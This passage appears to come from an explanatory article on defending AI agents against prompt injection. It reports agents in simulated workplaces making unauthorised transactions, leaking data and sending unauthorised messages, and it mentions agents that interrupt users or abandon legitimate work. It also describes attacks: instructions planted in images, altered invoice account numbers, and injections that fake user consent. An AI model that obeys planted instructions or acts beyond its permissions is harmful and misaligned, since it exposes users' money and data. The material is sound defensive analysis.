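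A second layer adds less protection if it misses the same attacks as the first. Suppose the detector and the action filter each miss 5% of attacks. Then 0.25% get past both if their failures are independent, and 5% if they miss the same attacks. Anthropic expects its two layers to fail independently because one examines incoming material and the other examines outgoing actions. The browser results support combining them, but a planted instruction could get past both if it looks like a normal part of the task.

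### Separating instructions from content

A stricter approach prevents an agent from following any instructions in outside material. *Foundational Challenges* proposes using one model for planning and another for reading. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the invoice in a photograph. The planning model, which never sees the photograph, writes the steps: read the amount and the account number, compare them with the saved supplier details, ask the user, and pay. The reading model looks at the photograph and returns only the amount and the account number.

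If the photograph also contains an instruction to email the customer list to a stranger, the system doesn't send it, because the plan has no email step and the reading model can't add one. But an attacker who changes the account number on the invoice can still redirect the payment, unless the comparison with the saved supplier catches the change. The design protects only the sequence of actions, so the values used in them need separate checks.

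An agent with a fixed plan is less flexible. If a user photographs assembly instructions and asks the agent to order the parts they call for, it can't do so without letting the photograph influence the plan. Developers can fix less of a task in advance when it depends more on what the agent finds along the way.

Trusted and untrusted content are harder to separate in a screenshot than in text. When an agent reads a page as text, software can label which parts come from the website and which from the browser. PYMNTS mentions a Microsoft technique called spotlighting, which isolates untrusted input in this way. A screenshot combines the browser's buttons, the user's email and a stranger's advertisement in one image, and the encoder mixes information between the image's patches. Software can safely label the whole screenshot as untrusted, but the agent still has to rely on it to decide where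 to click.

### What a confirmation policy achieves

OpenAI measured how much it helps to require an agent to ask the user before taking consequential actions. The researchers placed models in simulated workplaces with email, browsers and sales software, and used ambiguous instructions and complex permissions to provoke mistakes. They then repeated the tests with a written policy stating when the agent must stop and ask. The table shows how often each unwanted outcome occurred.

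| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unwanted outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

For Sol, the policy cut unauthorised transactions by four-fifths but data leaks by only slightly more than a third. A purchase is an obvious point to stop, but an agent can leak data through an action that looks routine. For Astra, better training had already prevented most of the mistakes, and the policy added little.

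The policy is an instruction to the model, so the model still decides whether a case requires confirmation. An attacker could defeat the policy by injecting an instruction that makes the model act as if the user had already agreed. Software that blocks every payment until the user presses a button would give stronger protection. The test used ambiguity to provoke mistakes, so it doesn't directly measure protection against an attacker.

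OpenAI's comparison covers the policy's benefit but not its drawbacks, such as how often the agent interrupted users or abandoned legitimate work. These drawbacks can be large even for a good safeguard. If one image in 10,000 carries an attack, a detector that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless images would flag 95 of the 100 attacks in a million images, along with about 10,000 harmless images. Roughly 99% of the alarms would be false, and users who have dismissed hundreds of them may approve a real attack without reading the warning.

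### A survey that favours limits on the system

Sun, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, compared 15 defences and concluded that limits on the system protect more strongly and consistently than changes to the model. Their argument borrows a formula for the capacity of a communication channel:

$$C=B\log_2(1+S/N)$$

S is the meaningful information in the input, and N is noise, including an attacker's changes. B is the bandwidth, defined here as the entropy of the actions the system still allows, a measure of how many different things the agent could do.

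Defences inside the model bring diminishing returns because they improve the ratio S/N, which appears inside a logarithm. Raising the ratio from 15 to 31 increases the logarithm by 25%, from 4 to 5, but raising it from 1,023 to 2,047 increases the logarithm by 10%, from 10 to 11. Restrictions on the agent's actions change B, which multiplies the whole expression.

The conclusion is plausible, but the formula supports it only weakly. It was developed for signals disturbed by random noise, whereas an attacker chooses the worst input available. Sun and colleagues call their use of it an "interpretive abstraction", so the diminishing returns come from the formula they chose, not from measurements of attacks. They scored the 15 defences on the Defense Coverage Index, which they devised as part of the same framework, so the scores aren't independent confirmation.

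Entropy is also a poor measure of danger. An agent with 1,024 equally likely actions has an entropy of 10 bits, and one with eight has 3 bits. The agent with eight can still be more dangerous if one of its actions is an unrestricted bank transfer and the other agent's actions only allow reading. A developer would have to consider what each action can do as well as how many there are.

Sun and colleagues also recommend dividing systems into compartments, so that an attacker who takes over one component can't reach the others, and shutting the system down automatically when all other defences fail. Compartments would directly address the problem found in the agentic browsers. A shutdown depends on detecting the attack in time, and an attacker could trigger it to interrupt the service.

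### Harm that containment cannot prevent

Limits on a model's actions don't help when its answer is itself harmful. In the oncology study, printed text made models describe cancers as healthy tissue. A doctor who trusted that description could miss the tumour, without the model ever opening a forbidden link or sending a message. A jailbroken model that explains how to make a weapon also does harm through its answer alone.

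A developer can filter harmful answers before the user receives them, but the filter also makes mistakes in recognising harm, so better refusal training is still necessary. OpenAI tests refusals with forbidden requests that combine text and images, and reports that Astra generally handled them more safely than Sol. A filter for false descriptions of images would be harder to build, because it would have to determine what the image shows.

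Permissions also fail to prevent errors when the wrong action is a permitted one. A vehicle must be able to stop and to go, so no restriction on its actions can correct a model that misreads a red light. An altered photograph may mislead an agent with permission to buy one product into choosing the wrong one.

Asking a person to confirm an action helps only if the person has information that the attacker hasn't corrupted. If the agent writes the confirmation message after misreading an invoice, the message may repeat the false account number. Software can reduce this risk by showing the recipient from saved records next to the one in the pending payment. A blind user who asks what a photograph shows may have nothing to compare the answer with. A second model with a different encoder might catch some optimised noise, because noise that fools one model often doesn't work on another, but both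 models would read the same false label.
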